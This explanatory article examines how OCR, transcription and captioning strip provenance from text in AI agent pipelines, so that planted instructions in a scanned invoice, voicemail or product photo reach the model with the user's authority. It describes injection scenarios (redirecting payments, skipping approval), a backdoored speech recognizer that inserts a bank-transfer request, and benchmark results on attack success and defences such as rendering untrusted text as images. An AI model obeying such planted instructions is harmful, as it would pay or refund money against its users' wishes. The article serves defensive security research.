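# How OCR, Transcription and Captioning Erase the Source of Text in AI Agent Pipelines

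## Prompt injection and provenance in agent pipelines

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker gets words into the model's input, and the model treats them as an instruction from somebody entitled to give one. In indirect prompt injection, a third party, rather than the developer or the user, plants the instruction in content an AI agent will read later, such as a web page, an email or an attachment. The user is the victim and may never notice the planted words.

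An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs the model can call to fetch a page, search a mailbox or pay a bill. The agent pipeline is the chain of software steps and model calls through which the agent reads input and takes actions. Much of that input starts out as scans, recordings or photographs, which many pipelines turn into text before the language model reads them, using optical character recognition (OCR, which turns pictures of writing into text), speech transcription or automatic captioning. Each of these steps, called a conversion stage, passes on the words but usually drops most of their provenance, the record of where content came from and what happened to it on the way.

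### An invoice, a voicemail and a photo

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm asks an accounts agent to work through the morning's post, enter the bills and pay whatever is due. The post includes a scanned invoice, a voicemail from a supplier and a photo of a kettle that a customer wants to return. Somebody outside the firm has put a sentence addressed to the agent into each of them. The instruction on the invoice is to pay into a different bank account, the one in the voicemail is to skip the usual approval, and the one in the photo is to refund the full price.

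| Item | What the bookkeeper sees or hears | What the language model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned invoice | A letterhead, a table of charges and, in small print below the footer, a line about another bank account | Lines of plain text, with the small print after the total and looking like every other line |
| Voicemail | A supplier's clerk asking about a late payment, then a second, fainter voice speaking to the agent | One paragraph of transcript, in which the second voice's sentence runs on from the clerk's |
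| Product photo | A dented kettle beside its box, with a printed sticker on the box | A caption describing the kettle and the box, with the sticker's sentence worked into the description |

The bookkeeper can see that new bank details are in small print under a footer, which is strange, and can hear a second voice on a supplier's call, which is even stranger. This pipeline passes none of these cues to the model, though converters differ in what they keep.

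The agent's software must then place the converted text in the model's input, which is a list of messages. The system message carries the developer's general instructions, the user message carries the request, and tool results carry whatever the tools returned. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes a loop in which the model writes a message to a tool, the tool runs, the software appends the tool's response to the conversation, and the model runs again, until it ends its turn. Before each model run, the software splits the messages into tokens, units such as words or pieces of words, and joins them into one sequence. Special tokens mark where each type of message begins, as Wallace, Xiao and colleagues explained in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024).

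A developer in a hurry pastes the three conversions into the user message, below the bookkeeper's request, while a more careful one returns them as tool results. Providers format tool results differently. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) compares four common request formats from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's two formats give tool results their own type, while Anthropic's puts them in structured blocks inside a user message. The paper still counts those blocks as tool content because they keep their structure, which pasted text does not.

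### Instructions and data in one channel

Older systems also mixed commands with data. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could send commands to the switch by whistling. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) explains that Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard, stopped this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers now use prepared statements, which reserve a slot for the typed value so that the database never treats it as a command.

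A language model receives instructions and data in a single sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for either. Even the tokens that mark the start of a user message are part of that sequence. The model learned in training how to interpret them, and nothing outside the model enforces that interpretation. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes current defences as attempts to overlay the concepts of instruction and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the ...". An NCSC official quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* said that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", and concluded that developers may never stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection.

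Software probably can't, in general, sort instructions from data before the model reads the text. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues that no message is inherently one or the other, and gives the example of an email that is plain information in one context and amounts to a directive in another. Similarly, an ordinary invoice is full of imperatives: pay by this date, quote this reference, use this account. If the bookkeeper wants a summary, these are facts to report, but if the bookkeeper wants the bill paid, the agent has to act on some of them. A filter that deleted every imperative would make the agent useless for accounts work. Genuine and planted bank details can have the same grammar, so telling them apart depends on who put them there and what the bookkeeper meant the invoice to determine.

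For this reason the NCSC suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider can steer into using authority the outsider lacks, for the outsider's benefit. Here, the accounts agent can pay money out of the firm's account, but whoever wrote the small print on the invoice cannot.

### The first demonstrations, in 2023

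Security writers were describing prompt injection in 2022, but the concept of indirect prompt injection dates from February 2023. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that everyone had assumed the attacker was the person typing. Once an application fetches documents for its model, anyone who can get text into those documents can reach the model too. The team demonstrated this on Bing's chat service, which then ran on GPT-4. When a user opened the chat sidebar on a web page, instructions on the page affected the model even if the user could not see them. The team compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. The delivery routes they listed included emails, text that a user copies from an attacker's site into a chatbot, and images, for which they built an example.

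Five months later, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) tested prompt injection through images and sound in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. They used two small open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, which both accept images directly; PandaGPT also accepts audio. They first wrote the instruction on the image or spoke it in the recording, but this did not work on either model. They then computed changes to the pixels or sound that pushed the model towards words they had chosen. When a user asked for a description, the model could still talk sensibly about the image while following the hidden instruction.

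Two details of that work remain more relevant than its technique. First, the attacker relies on an innocent user, who receives a picture by email and gives it to a chatbot that has no internet access. Second, in one form of the attack, the model's first reply contains the instruction, so the instruction enters the conversation history and the model follows it in later replies. By then the history records the instruction as the model's own words, with nothing linking it to the picture.

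Both papers are now of historical interest. The second presented proofs of concept that needed full access to the model's internals, and the changes were not designed to be invisible. Current models routinely read text in images, so attackers seldom need such elaborate methods.

### The instruction hierarchy

A model that cannot tell instructions from data by their form might still learn whose instructions take priority. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a ranking in which system messages have the highest privilege, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and finally tool results. The model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are consistent with higher-ranked ones. If a developer has set up a car-sales bot and a user asks for answers in Spanish, the model should comply because the request fits the developer's purpose. If the user tries to turn the bot into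 a gardening helper, the model should ignore the attempt or refuse. The team was stricter with web pages and tool results, treating every instruction found there as one to ignore.

They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on conflicts of this kind, rewarding the answer it would have given had it never seen the lower-ranked instruction. Robustness rose by up to 63% on their tests, but the model also refused some harmless requests. That model is long obsolete, but OpenAI still uses the idea. Its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool, and reports a new round of training on a version of GPT-5 Mini. The score on an internal test of conflicts between system and user messages rose from 0.84 to 0.95, and resistance to injections in tool results improved on two benchmarks. This is real progress, but learned behavior can still fail,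 and a miss rate of even one in twenty would be uncomfortable in software that pays bills.

The scheme has a more basic dependency, which shows up when it is written out. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* defines a message as a piece of content $m$ paired with a privilege level $\ell$, and the model's context as a list of such pairs in order of time:

$$C = [(m_0, \ell_0), \dots, (m_n, \ell_n)], \qquad \text{sys} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{history} \succ \text{tool}.$$

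Each pair holds only one level. Let $r$ be the bookkeeper's request and let $o$, $t$ and $c$ be the OCR text, the transcript and the caption. The hurried developer's pipeline produces the single pair $(r \,\|\, o \,\|\, t \,\|\, c,\ \text{user})$, where $\|$ means "joined end to end", so text from all four sources gets the bookkeeper's level. The careful developer's pipeline produces $(r, \text{user})$, $(o, \text{tool})$, $(t, \text{tool})$ and $(c, \text{tool})$, which contain the same words but give only the request the user level. In the first case, a model could follow the hierarchy perfectly and still obey the invoice, because the software has labeled the invoice's text as if the bookkeeper had written it.

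*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a better definition of privilege, which it assigns to each instruction according to how much the system's designer trusts the instruction's source. The paper notes that one message can hold several instructions, but that current work assigns privilege by fixed role (system, user or tool). The role is a proxy for the source, and it works well enough as long as the software never mixes sources in one message.

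Under OpenAI's 2025 specification, images, audio, file attachments, quoted text and tool results have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. Unquoted plain text in a user message has the user's authority. The small print on the invoice therefore has no authority when it is part of a picture attached to the bookkeeper's message, or when its OCR text appears in a tool result or a quoted block. But if the pipeline pastes the OCR output as ordinary text below the bookkeeper's request, the small print has the same authority as the bookkeeper's own words.

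OpenAI plainly knew about this. Its specification describes the user role as, among other things, a "catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". OpenAI urges developers to put outside text in marked blocks. When outside text is unmarked, the model is supposed to guess where it begins and ends and treat it as if it were in quotation marks. In one example, a user pastes in an article that ends with a request to search the user's mailbox and forward the results. The model is supposed to do the task the user asked for, point out the odd request and wait for the user's answer.

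This is sensible advice, but it works best when the planted instruction is out of place, and a line about where to send the money is normal on an invoice. Under the specification, the model should also check with the user before any consequential action if the provenance of an instruction is unclear. That check would save the firm's money if the model noticed that the provenance was unclear, but pasted text gives it little reason to notice.

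OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the chain of command, OpenAI's name for its ranking, "remains fundamentally unchanged", but that the new version lists manipulation by third parties as a separate risk.

Instructions in images and audio have never had a settled rank. Wallace and colleagues trained on text alone and left other media for later, but they compared their method with a simple system prompt that ranked instructions in images or audio above text from tools and uploaded documents. The invoice's sentence would lose rank under that prompt when an OCR tool turned it into text, whereas it gains rank under the 2025 specification if the text is pasted into the user message. Either way, the conversion changes how much a stranger's sentence counts without anyone at the firm having decided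 that it should.

### Provenance and trust labels

A message's role is a crude example of a trust label, a mark attached to data that sets how far its source may influence the agent's actions. Provenance is the set of facts about where the data came from and how it arrived, such as the page and attachment a line appeared in, the address that sent it, and the OCR program that read it. A trust label records a decision based on those facts, for instance that content from outside the firm may supply an invoice number but may not change a payee. Whoever sets the label without them is guessing.

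Web browsers can usually tell where a page's scripts came from and restrict them accordingly, because most scripts load from explicit addresses over an encrypted connection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, makes this comparison and finds that agents lack both protections: the source of an instruction is hard to establish, and the limits on what a newly met instruction can do are "probabilistic at best". The paper recommends that developers treat the model as an untrusted component and keep the labels, and the checks on them, in ordinary software outside it. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data, and a long run of broken defences supports this. The paper also acknowledges a weakness in its own approach,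 which is that labels have to follow data as it moves, but a language model mixes all its inputs together.

Conversion happens before that mixing, while the sources are still separate. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for when a component accepts an earlier component's output without checking it. Schwarz gives OCR and speech recognition as examples, because developers tend to regard their output as neutral and handle it much like a user's prompt. The paper's experiments used text-only sessions, so this point is based on how pipelines are designed and not on measurements of OCR or speech recognition. It seems fair in the case of the accounts agent, since OCR software can copy every character on the invoice correctly without establishing who wrote them. Schwarz recommends treating converted content as untrusted until something explicitly reclassifies it.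 Under that rule, the new bank details would remain an outsider's claim, whichever message carried them, until somebody at the firm had confirmed the account.

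## What converters record and what they pass on

A pipeline can treat the invoice's small print as an outsider's claim only if some record of the outsider still accompanies the words when the model reads them. Conversion can lose three parts of that record. The first is the medium, which is the fact that the words came from a picture or a recording. The second is the circumstances, such as where the words were on the page, how visible they were, who spoke them and the converter's confidence score. The third is the source, meaning the person or organization that supplied the file.

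Converters compute a good deal about the circumstances of the text, but by default they leave most of it out of their output. They usually don't receive information about the source. For example, an OCR engine gets the scan but not the email it came with.

### OCR: words with positions, then plain text

An OCR engine receives a grid of pixels. Tesseract, a widely used open-source engine, first divides the page into blocks, paragraphs, lines and words. A neural network then reads each line and scores the characters it finds, and the engine turns those scores into a confidence for each word. The program then has the text, a bounding rectangle and a confidence for every word on the invoice.

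Two open formats can store all of this. hOCR is ordinary HTML with the extra details in its attributes. ALTO (Analyzed Layout and Text Object) is an XML format that the Library of Congress maintains, and libraries use it for digitized newspapers and books. If the invoice is an A4 page at 300 dots per inch, one word of the small print might look like this, in hOCR and then in ALTO:

```
<span class='ocrx_word' title='bbox 212 3290 300 3308; x_wconf 71'>account</span>

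<String HPOS="212" VPOS="3290" WIDTH="88" HEIGHT="18" WC="0.71" CONTENT="account"/>
```

The four numbers after "bbox" are the left, top, right and bottom edges of the word in pixels, and "x_wconf" is the confidence out of 100. ALTO gives the left and top edges, the width and height, and the confidence as a fraction. From either line, a program can calculate that the word is 18 pixels high, or about 1.5 millimetres on paper, and that it starts 94% of the way down a page 3,508 pixels high. A simple rule could then flag any payment details in tiny print below the total.

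Even these formats have gaps. Tesseract's hOCR has no field for color, so pale gray print that a person would miss looks the same in the output as black print if the engine reads both equally well. ALTO has an optional font color attribute, but the engine has to fill it in. Both formats can store the name of the image file, which is some help if the firm names its files carefully, but not if the scanner gives them generic numbered names.

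Most of this is academic for the accounts agent, because Tesseract writes plain text unless the developer asks for something else. Its popular Python wrapper, pytesseract, has one function that returns a string and another that returns a table of words with positions and confidences. The string is much easier to put in a prompt. It keeps the line breaks and a rough reading order, and that's all that remains of the layout. (A PDF may also have a text layer, machine-readable text that can differ from the visible page, and a pipeline that reads it skips OCR altogether.)

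### Speech recognition: times, but usually no speakers

A speech recognizer receives a waveform. Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recognition model, converts up to 30 seconds of audio at a time into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. An encoder turns the chart into lists of numbers, and a decoder writes the words one token at a time.

Whisper's Python package returns the full text, the language and a list of segments. For the second, fainter voice on the supplier's voicemail, a segment might include these fields:

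```
{"start": 21.4, "end": 25.0, "text": "...", "avg_logprob": -0.82, "no_speech_prob": 0.31}
```

The first two numbers are times in seconds. The third is the average log probability of the segment's tokens, and since $e^{-0.82} \approx 0.44$, the model gave the tokens it chose a typical probability of 44%. The clerk's clearer speech might score $-0.21$, which is 81%. The last field estimates the chance that the segment contains no speech. A program could recheck the recording when confidence drops suddenly, but programs usually take the full text and ignore the segments.

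No field records who is speaking. Diarization, which often runs as a separate program, tells voices apart and marks stretches of audio with labels such as "SPEAKER_00" and "SPEAKER_01". It could show that two people spoke on the voicemail, but identifying them would require speaker verification against a stored sample of each voice. WebVTT, the web's caption format, can hold the speaker's name in a tag next to each timed line.

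Speech recognizers hold some information about the speaker internally. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) showed this in *You Are the Trigger* by sabotaging speech models, including Whisper, so that one person's voice changed the output. On recordings of that person that weren't used in training, the altered Whisper-medium made the planted change 90.2% of the time, compared with 1.7% for other speakers. The team's training first made speaker identity easier to extract, so the result doesn't mean that an ordinary Whisper clearly represents who is talking. But someone reading the transcripts couldn't tell what triggered the change, because the text doesn't include the speaker's identity.

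A cascaded voice agent transcribes speech first and gives its language model only the transcript, so the model cannot check the transcript against the audio. In *EVA-Bench*, a benchmark for voice agents, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) judge the language model in such an agent on the transcript it received, because it "never sees or produces raw audio". They also point out that one wrong character in a confirmation code hardly affects the word error rate, the standard measure of transcription quality, but makes the code useless to the caller. The same is true of a bank account number. Whisper can return a probability for each word if the developer requests it, and a low probability for the account number would be a good reason for the agent to ask again.

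### Captioning: one string in new words

A captioning model typically receives a resized image, divides it into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A decoder then writes a description from those numbers. The default output is a single string. For the customer's photo, it might be "A dented kettle beside its box, which has a sticker on it asking for a full refund."

That caption is good because it attributes the request to the sticker. A worse one would be "A dented kettle that qualifies for a full refund." OCR copies the sticker's words, so a careful reader may still notice that they sound addressed to the agent. A caption can paraphrase them, so that a stranger's claim looks like the captioning model's own observation. No software can mark the words as a quotation afterwards, because the original wording is gone.

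The caption string also has no positions or confidence scores for its parts. The decoder computes a probability for each token, but this measures how likely the wording is given the image and the words so far, and a fluent caption can still be wrong. Some models can return more, such as Microsoft's Florence-2, which has a mode that returns each piece of text it finds in an image with its outline, but a developer who asks for a caption gets only a sentence.

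### The invoice in five lines of code

Here is how the hurried developer's pipeline might handle the invoice, in simplified code:

```
1  page   = load_image(attachment.path)
2  words  = ocr(page)
3  text   = " ".join(word.text for word in words)
4  prompt = request + "\n" + text
5  reply  = model.run(role="user", content=prompt)
```

Line 1 drops the source, because "page" holds only pixels, while the sender's address and the time of arrival stay in "attachment". Line 2 produces words, each with a rectangle and a confidence score, and line 3 keeps only the text of each word. A function like pytesseract's, which returns a string directly, combines lines 2 and 3 in a single call, so the developer may never notice that the rectangles and scores existed.

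Before line 4, "text" is at least a separate variable that came out of an OCR call. Line 4 drops the medium by joining the bookkeeper's request and the invoice into one string, with no mark to show where the request ends.

The voicemail and the photo go through much the same five lines, with a different converter in line 2. For the photo, the circumstances are lost in line 2 itself, because the captioning model never lists the sticker's words separately.

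Developers have a fair reason to flatten the output. The hOCR above uses 81 characters for a seven-letter word, so a whole page in that form would be roughly ten times as long as its text, and providers charge by the token. But the details can be useful without going into the prompt. When line 4 runs, "attachment" and "words" are still in memory, so ordinary code could check the sender and the print size, or save both beside the text, at almost no cost.

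This gets harder later if the firm stores only the text, perhaps in a search index or the agent's long-term memory, because the agent may retrieve the small print for a request next month with no scan attached. Schwarz describes a general version of this problem, in which cached content re-enters a pipeline without a new check.

### What the message role adds

In line 5, the application assigns the user role to the whole string, which gives the invoice's text an authority that the invoice didn't have. In the message format that OpenAI (2025) describes, software outside the model always sets the role, even for messages whose content the model generates.

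The 2025 Model Spec also sets out how a model should use roles to decide what to obey. The model first collects the candidate instructions, which are those in the specification itself and those in unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. Each one takes the authority of the section or message that contains it. The model then sets aside any instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake. The rank of the invoice's words therefore depends on where the software puts them:

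| Where the invoice's words are | Authority of any instructions in them |
|---|---|
| In a picture or file attached to the user message | None by default |
| In a tool result, as OCR text | None by default |
| In the user message, inside quotation marks, JSON, XML or YAML | None by default |
| In the user message, as unquoted text | The user's |
| In the developer message, as unquoted text | The developer's, which outranks the user's |

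The case in the last row can easily happen by accident. Suppose a developer writes a template that describes the agent's job and ends with a slot for "the document to process". If the software fills the slot with OCR output and sends the result as the developer message, the invoice's text gets higher priority than the bookkeeper's instructions.

The model may still guess where the pasted material begins, in line with the specification, but an application that needs this guess has discarded the location it had two lines earlier.

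Experiments by Krčo and colleagues show how bad the outcome can be when software gives a transcript the user's role. In one, a sabotaged speech recognizer added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to what the speaker had said, and the team gave the transcript to an agent as its main user instruction. Agents running on GPT-4o and several Claude models made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. Those models are old now, and the attacker had to tamper with the recognizer beforehand, which is harder than leaving a voicemail. Still, the agents had little reason to refuse, because the request had the same role as the user's own words and nothing in the transcript showed that nobody had spoken it.

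Returning converted text as a tool result is clearly better, but the tool role records only that a program produced the text. The program's input may have come from anyone. One document reader might return a supplier's invoice, the firm's own payment policy and a leaflet pushed through the door, all with the same role.

This matters because "none by default" has exceptions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that the October 2025 revision let models treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority in some cases, where this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The specification's example is a coding assistant, which should normally follow the instruction files in its project. A bookkeeper who says "pay whatever is due" has arguably given the invoices some authority too, since the amounts and due dates have to come from them.

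To decide how far that delegation goes, OpenAI wants the model to consider which tool call produced the text, how trustworthy it is, and how much the user knows about and controls its contents. An instruction file in the current directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. These tests are sensible, but they depend on facts such as a file path or a web address. OCR text has nothing equivalent unless the software adds it, so under the specification the model is supposed to weigh evidence that lines 1 and 3 have already discarded.

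OpenAI recommends putting outside text in blocks named "untrusted_text", with YAML, JSON or XML as the fallback. With JSON and XML, the software has to escape certain characters in the OCR text, or a stray quotation mark or tag could end the block early. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Regarding the “untrusted_text blocks” Described in the Model Spec*, a developer asked whether they were using the correct format. They had wrapped the input to a meeting summarizer in a code block named "untrusted_text", and GPT-3.5 Turbo then seemed to treat instructions in the input as data.

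All these rules come from the October 2025 text. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 revision updates the chain of command and has a new subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other contextual evidence to understand what people want. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that the new guidance also covers context from tools, and that OpenAI still says its production models do not fully match the document.

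Mowshowitz found the two versions similar, so the table above probably still holds, though a developer who relies on a particular row should check it against the new wording. The emphasis on context may make converted text riskier, because a model expected to infer the bookkeeper's wishes from memories and tool results could treat an unlabeled transcript as evidence of them.

It is unclear how many pipelines paste converted text in this way. Schwarz's argument about OCR is conceptual. In Schwarz's text-only experiments, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and other models often inferred an intention from disguised or indirect text and then acted as if somebody had authorized it. Decoding disguised text resembles OCR, since both turn content from one form into another, but these experiments didn't measure how often an agent follows instructions in a scanned invoice.

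Schwarz proposes attaching provenance and explicit permissions to each segment of the model's context, and checking them before the text can affect a plan, a tool call or the agent's memory. This seems right for the invoice, where the program already has the relevant facts in memory. Countermind, Schwarz's blueprint for such a system, was untested when the paper appeared.

### Signed media and the authority to instruct

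Pipelines could keep track of who supplied a file if that information were put in the file and signed. The main open standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera, an editing program or an AI image generator can attach a manifest, which is a list of statements about how the file was made and edited. The manifest includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and the signer's digital signature protects both the hash and the statements. Anyone can check which certificate was used to sign the file and whether the contents have changed since.

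A valid signature is evidence of origin. It doesn't make the signed statements true or entitle the signer to give orders to somebody else's accounts agent. If the customer's phone signs the photo of the kettle, the credential is valid, but the sticker is still in the picture because the phone recorded what was in front of it.

A signed invoice would be more useful. If the certificate belongs to a supplier the firm already deals with, the signature is good evidence that no outsider changed the bank details on the way. The firm must still decide whether a supplier may change its bank details by invoice at all, which no signature can settle, and many firms would insist on a phone call. A statement in the manifest that agents should obey the document wouldn't settle it either, because the sender would only be granting itself permission.

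An ordinary conversion also drops the credential. The manifest is usually stored in the file beside the image data, and line 1 of the code extracts only the pixels. Even if the manifest were kept, it could not verify the OCR text, because its hash matches the original file and the text is a different sequence of bytes that may contain misreadings. C2PA also allows an invisible watermark that helps software find a missing manifest, which can help when a website strips a photo's metadata. But OCR discards the watermark too, because it keeps the letters and not the pixels that hold the watermark.

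To get this benefit, a pipeline has to verify the manifest before line 1 and store the result with the text. Under C2PA, a program that edits a file can sign a new manifest that lists the earlier file as an ingredient. An OCR program could in principle do the same to link its text to a particular scan. The pipeline would still need a label propagation rule to turn that link into a trust label for the text. For a scan of a paper invoice, the only signature might come from the bookkeeper's own scanner, and it would cover the letterhead and the small print alike.

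## Why the same instruction is obeyed more often as text

Converters drop the medium a sentence came from, such as a picture or a recording. The medium doesn't identify who put the sentence there, but it can affect whether a model obeys it. Models that accept both text and pictures are usually much less likely to obey an instruction in a picture than the same instruction in text, a difference researchers call the modality gap. Because of this gap, OCR can make the small print on the invoice more dangerous even when it copies every character correctly.

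### The same pages before and after OCR

In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted commands in documents and gave the documents to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. On 89 documents, the model carried out the planted command 1.11% of the time when given images of the pages, 41.80% when given OCR transcripts of those images, and 70.96% when given the original text.

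Each document came with a question for the model to answer. The system message told the model to treat the document as untrusted, and the user's message marked where the document began and ended. This setup was closer to the careful developer's pipeline than the hurried one's, yet the attack success rate was still nearly 38 times as high with OCR text as with images.

The commands were harmless, which made them easy to score. "Append" commands instructed the model to add a marker, a string that did not appear in the original document, on a new line after its answer. "Format" commands instructed it to put the marker and the answer on the same line.

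OCR errors gave little protection. When the team corrected the OCR text of the command, the rate at which the model reproduced the marker exactly rose by 14.44 percentage points, but the rate at which it attempted the command rose by only 3.33 points, too small a difference to be sure of. Misread characters in the command therefore explain little of the drop from 70.96% to 41.80%. Errors elsewhere on the page or a scrambled layout might explain the rest.

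The figure will probably be different in other pipelines, and often smaller. The OCR comparison tested one small model on a question-answering task, with no tools to misuse. It also left out "replace" commands, which told the model to give a fixed phrase instead of an answer. Qwen already obeyed those in 77.96% of page images, so OCR had little room to raise that rate.

Placement mattered too. In the OCR comparison, the commands sat inside the document's own text. When they were worded differently and given a separate page, Qwen exactly completed append commands in 51% to 59% of images and format commands in 74% to 78%, so OCR would have had much less room to increase compliance.

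### Six models and three kinds of command

The team's main experiment compared original text with images of the same text, without OCR, using 191 documents and six models. Each cell below gives the attack success rate in percent, first for text and then for images.

| Model | Append | Format | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78 → 5.01 | 71.72 → 11.35 | 98.73 → 77.96 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95 → 0.00 | 72.12 → 0.00 | 29.53 → 1.12 |
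| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.46 → 0.00 | 5.11 → 0.00 | 0.93 → 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97 → 47.27 | 97.85 → 59.79 | 30.57 → 0.24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10 → 4.48 | 61.63 → 1.92 | 0.24 → 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87 → 0.61 | 89.26 → 6.69 | 3.60 → 0.00 |

The models obeyed commands less often as images than as text in all 18 comparisons, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the model and the command. Haiku rarely obeyed planted text, so OCR could do little harm. Gemini obeyed about half of the append and format commands even as images. Testing Qwen with append commands alone would have suggested that page images were fairly safe, but it obeyed commands in page images to replace its whole answer about four times in five.

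With some models, an attacker can also overcome most of the disadvantage of using an image by trying a few more times. In a further test on 60 documents, Liu and colleagues counted a success if any of up to eight different commands worked. With one attempt, Qwen's success rate for append commands was 37.37 points lower for images than for text. With eight, it was 3.33 points lower. Gemini's gap for append and format commands closed in much the same way, while GPT-5-nano's gap stayed clear throughout.

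### Reading an instruction without obeying it

The models could read many of the commands in images that they didn't obey. The team tested this by asking three models to copy out the passage that contained the command. Gemini copied 91% of the append commands and 98% of the format commands from images, but when it had a question to answer, it obeyed only 38% and 58% of them, respectively. GPT-5-nano copied more than half and obeyed none. Qwen copied 67% of the append commands and also obeyed none.

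When the team ran the same test with text, asking Qwen to copy out 90 replace commands, Qwen obeyed 89 of them instead. A low copying score can therefore mean that the model obeyed the command, not that it failed to read it.

Other checks also suggest that misreading the images is not the main cause. On the 46 documents whose questions Qwen answered perfectly from both text and images, it obeyed append commands in 72.39% of texts and 3.37% of images. Another test kept the pages the same and varied whether the user's message prohibited or permitted the kind of operation commanded in the document. With permission, Gemini carried out every append and format command in both text and images, and Qwen's rates on images rose markedly, so the commands in the images had been legible.

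Because Qwen's weights are public, the team could also trace the command inside the model. They did this through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other tokens as it processes each one. For 48 documents, they blocked all other tokens from drawing on the tokens that held the command. In text, this cut exact success from 90.63% to zero for append commands and from 83.33% to zero for format commands. In images, the rates fell only from 53.13% to 46.88% and from 79.17% to 76.04%. Qwen stopped obeying commands in images only when the team blocked attention to the whole page.

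The likely reason is the vision encoder, which turns a page into visual tokens before the language model receives it. The encoder lets each patch of the page influence the others, so information about the command spreads across the whole page. The team confirmed this by blocking the command's own positions and replacing the visual features of the rest of the page. Qwen no longer obeyed when the replacements came from a clean page, and when they came from a page whose command named a different marker, it wrote that marker.

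This matters for trust labels, though it doesn't explain why models obey pictures less. Software can mark a span of text as untrusted and, at least in an open model, could block the model from reading it. Marking the rectangle around the invoice's small print wouldn't work the same way, because the encoder has already mixed information from the small print into its encoding of the letterhead. To keep the small print from the model, software would have to crop it out or cover it before encoding the page.

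### Rendering untrusted text as an image

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a defence called Pictionary that uses the modality gap. Software does the reverse of OCR, turning all untrusted text into an image of black letters on a white background before giving it to the model. The developer's instructions and the user's request stay as text. The defence needs no retraining or filter.

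The team first ran a test without an attack, using 21 pairs of conflicting instructions, such as one to answer in French and one to answer in German. Six models followed nearly all of the instructions when given one at a time, whether as text or as an image. The team then gave each model both instructions at once, one as text and one as an image, and varied the order and which instruction took which form. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the text about twice as often as the image, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often.

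They then tested ten models on two prompt injection benchmarks. In DirectInject, the user supplies a document, such as an email or a résumé, and asks questions about it. The document contains an instruction to call an unrelated tool, and the attack succeeds if the model calls it. In AgentDojo, an agent carries out multi-step tasks in simulated banking, office, travel and chat software, and the planted instruction arrives in a tool result. Here the attack succeeds only if the agent achieves the attacker's exact goal, such as a transfer to a particular account.

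Fixed attacks can make a defence look better than it is, so the team also let attackers adapt to it. One automated attacker used reinforcement learning to improve a short piece of added text. Another used a language model to write and revise whole attacks. Seven human experts spent 144 hours, for about $20,000, and submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model. The team pooled what all the attackers had found and replayed it, as text and as images, against six models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A case counted as a failure if any attack in the pool succeeded.

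Each cell again gives the attack success rate as text and then as an image, in percent.

| Model | DirectInject, fixed attacks | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | AgentDojo banking, pooled adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 14.3 → 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.8 | 97.6 → 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 19.0 → 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 → 0.0 | 29.2 → 7.7 | 83.3 → 31.0 |
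| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3 → 0.0 | 14.6 → 0.0 | not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4 → 7.1 | 50.8 → 12.3 | 77.8 → 40.0 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4 → 58.9 | 60.8 → 22.3 | not tested |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 → 64.3 | 32.3 → 23.8 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 → 55.4 | 83.1 → 41.5 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 → 46.4 | 90.0 → 49.2 | 100.0 → 97.8 |

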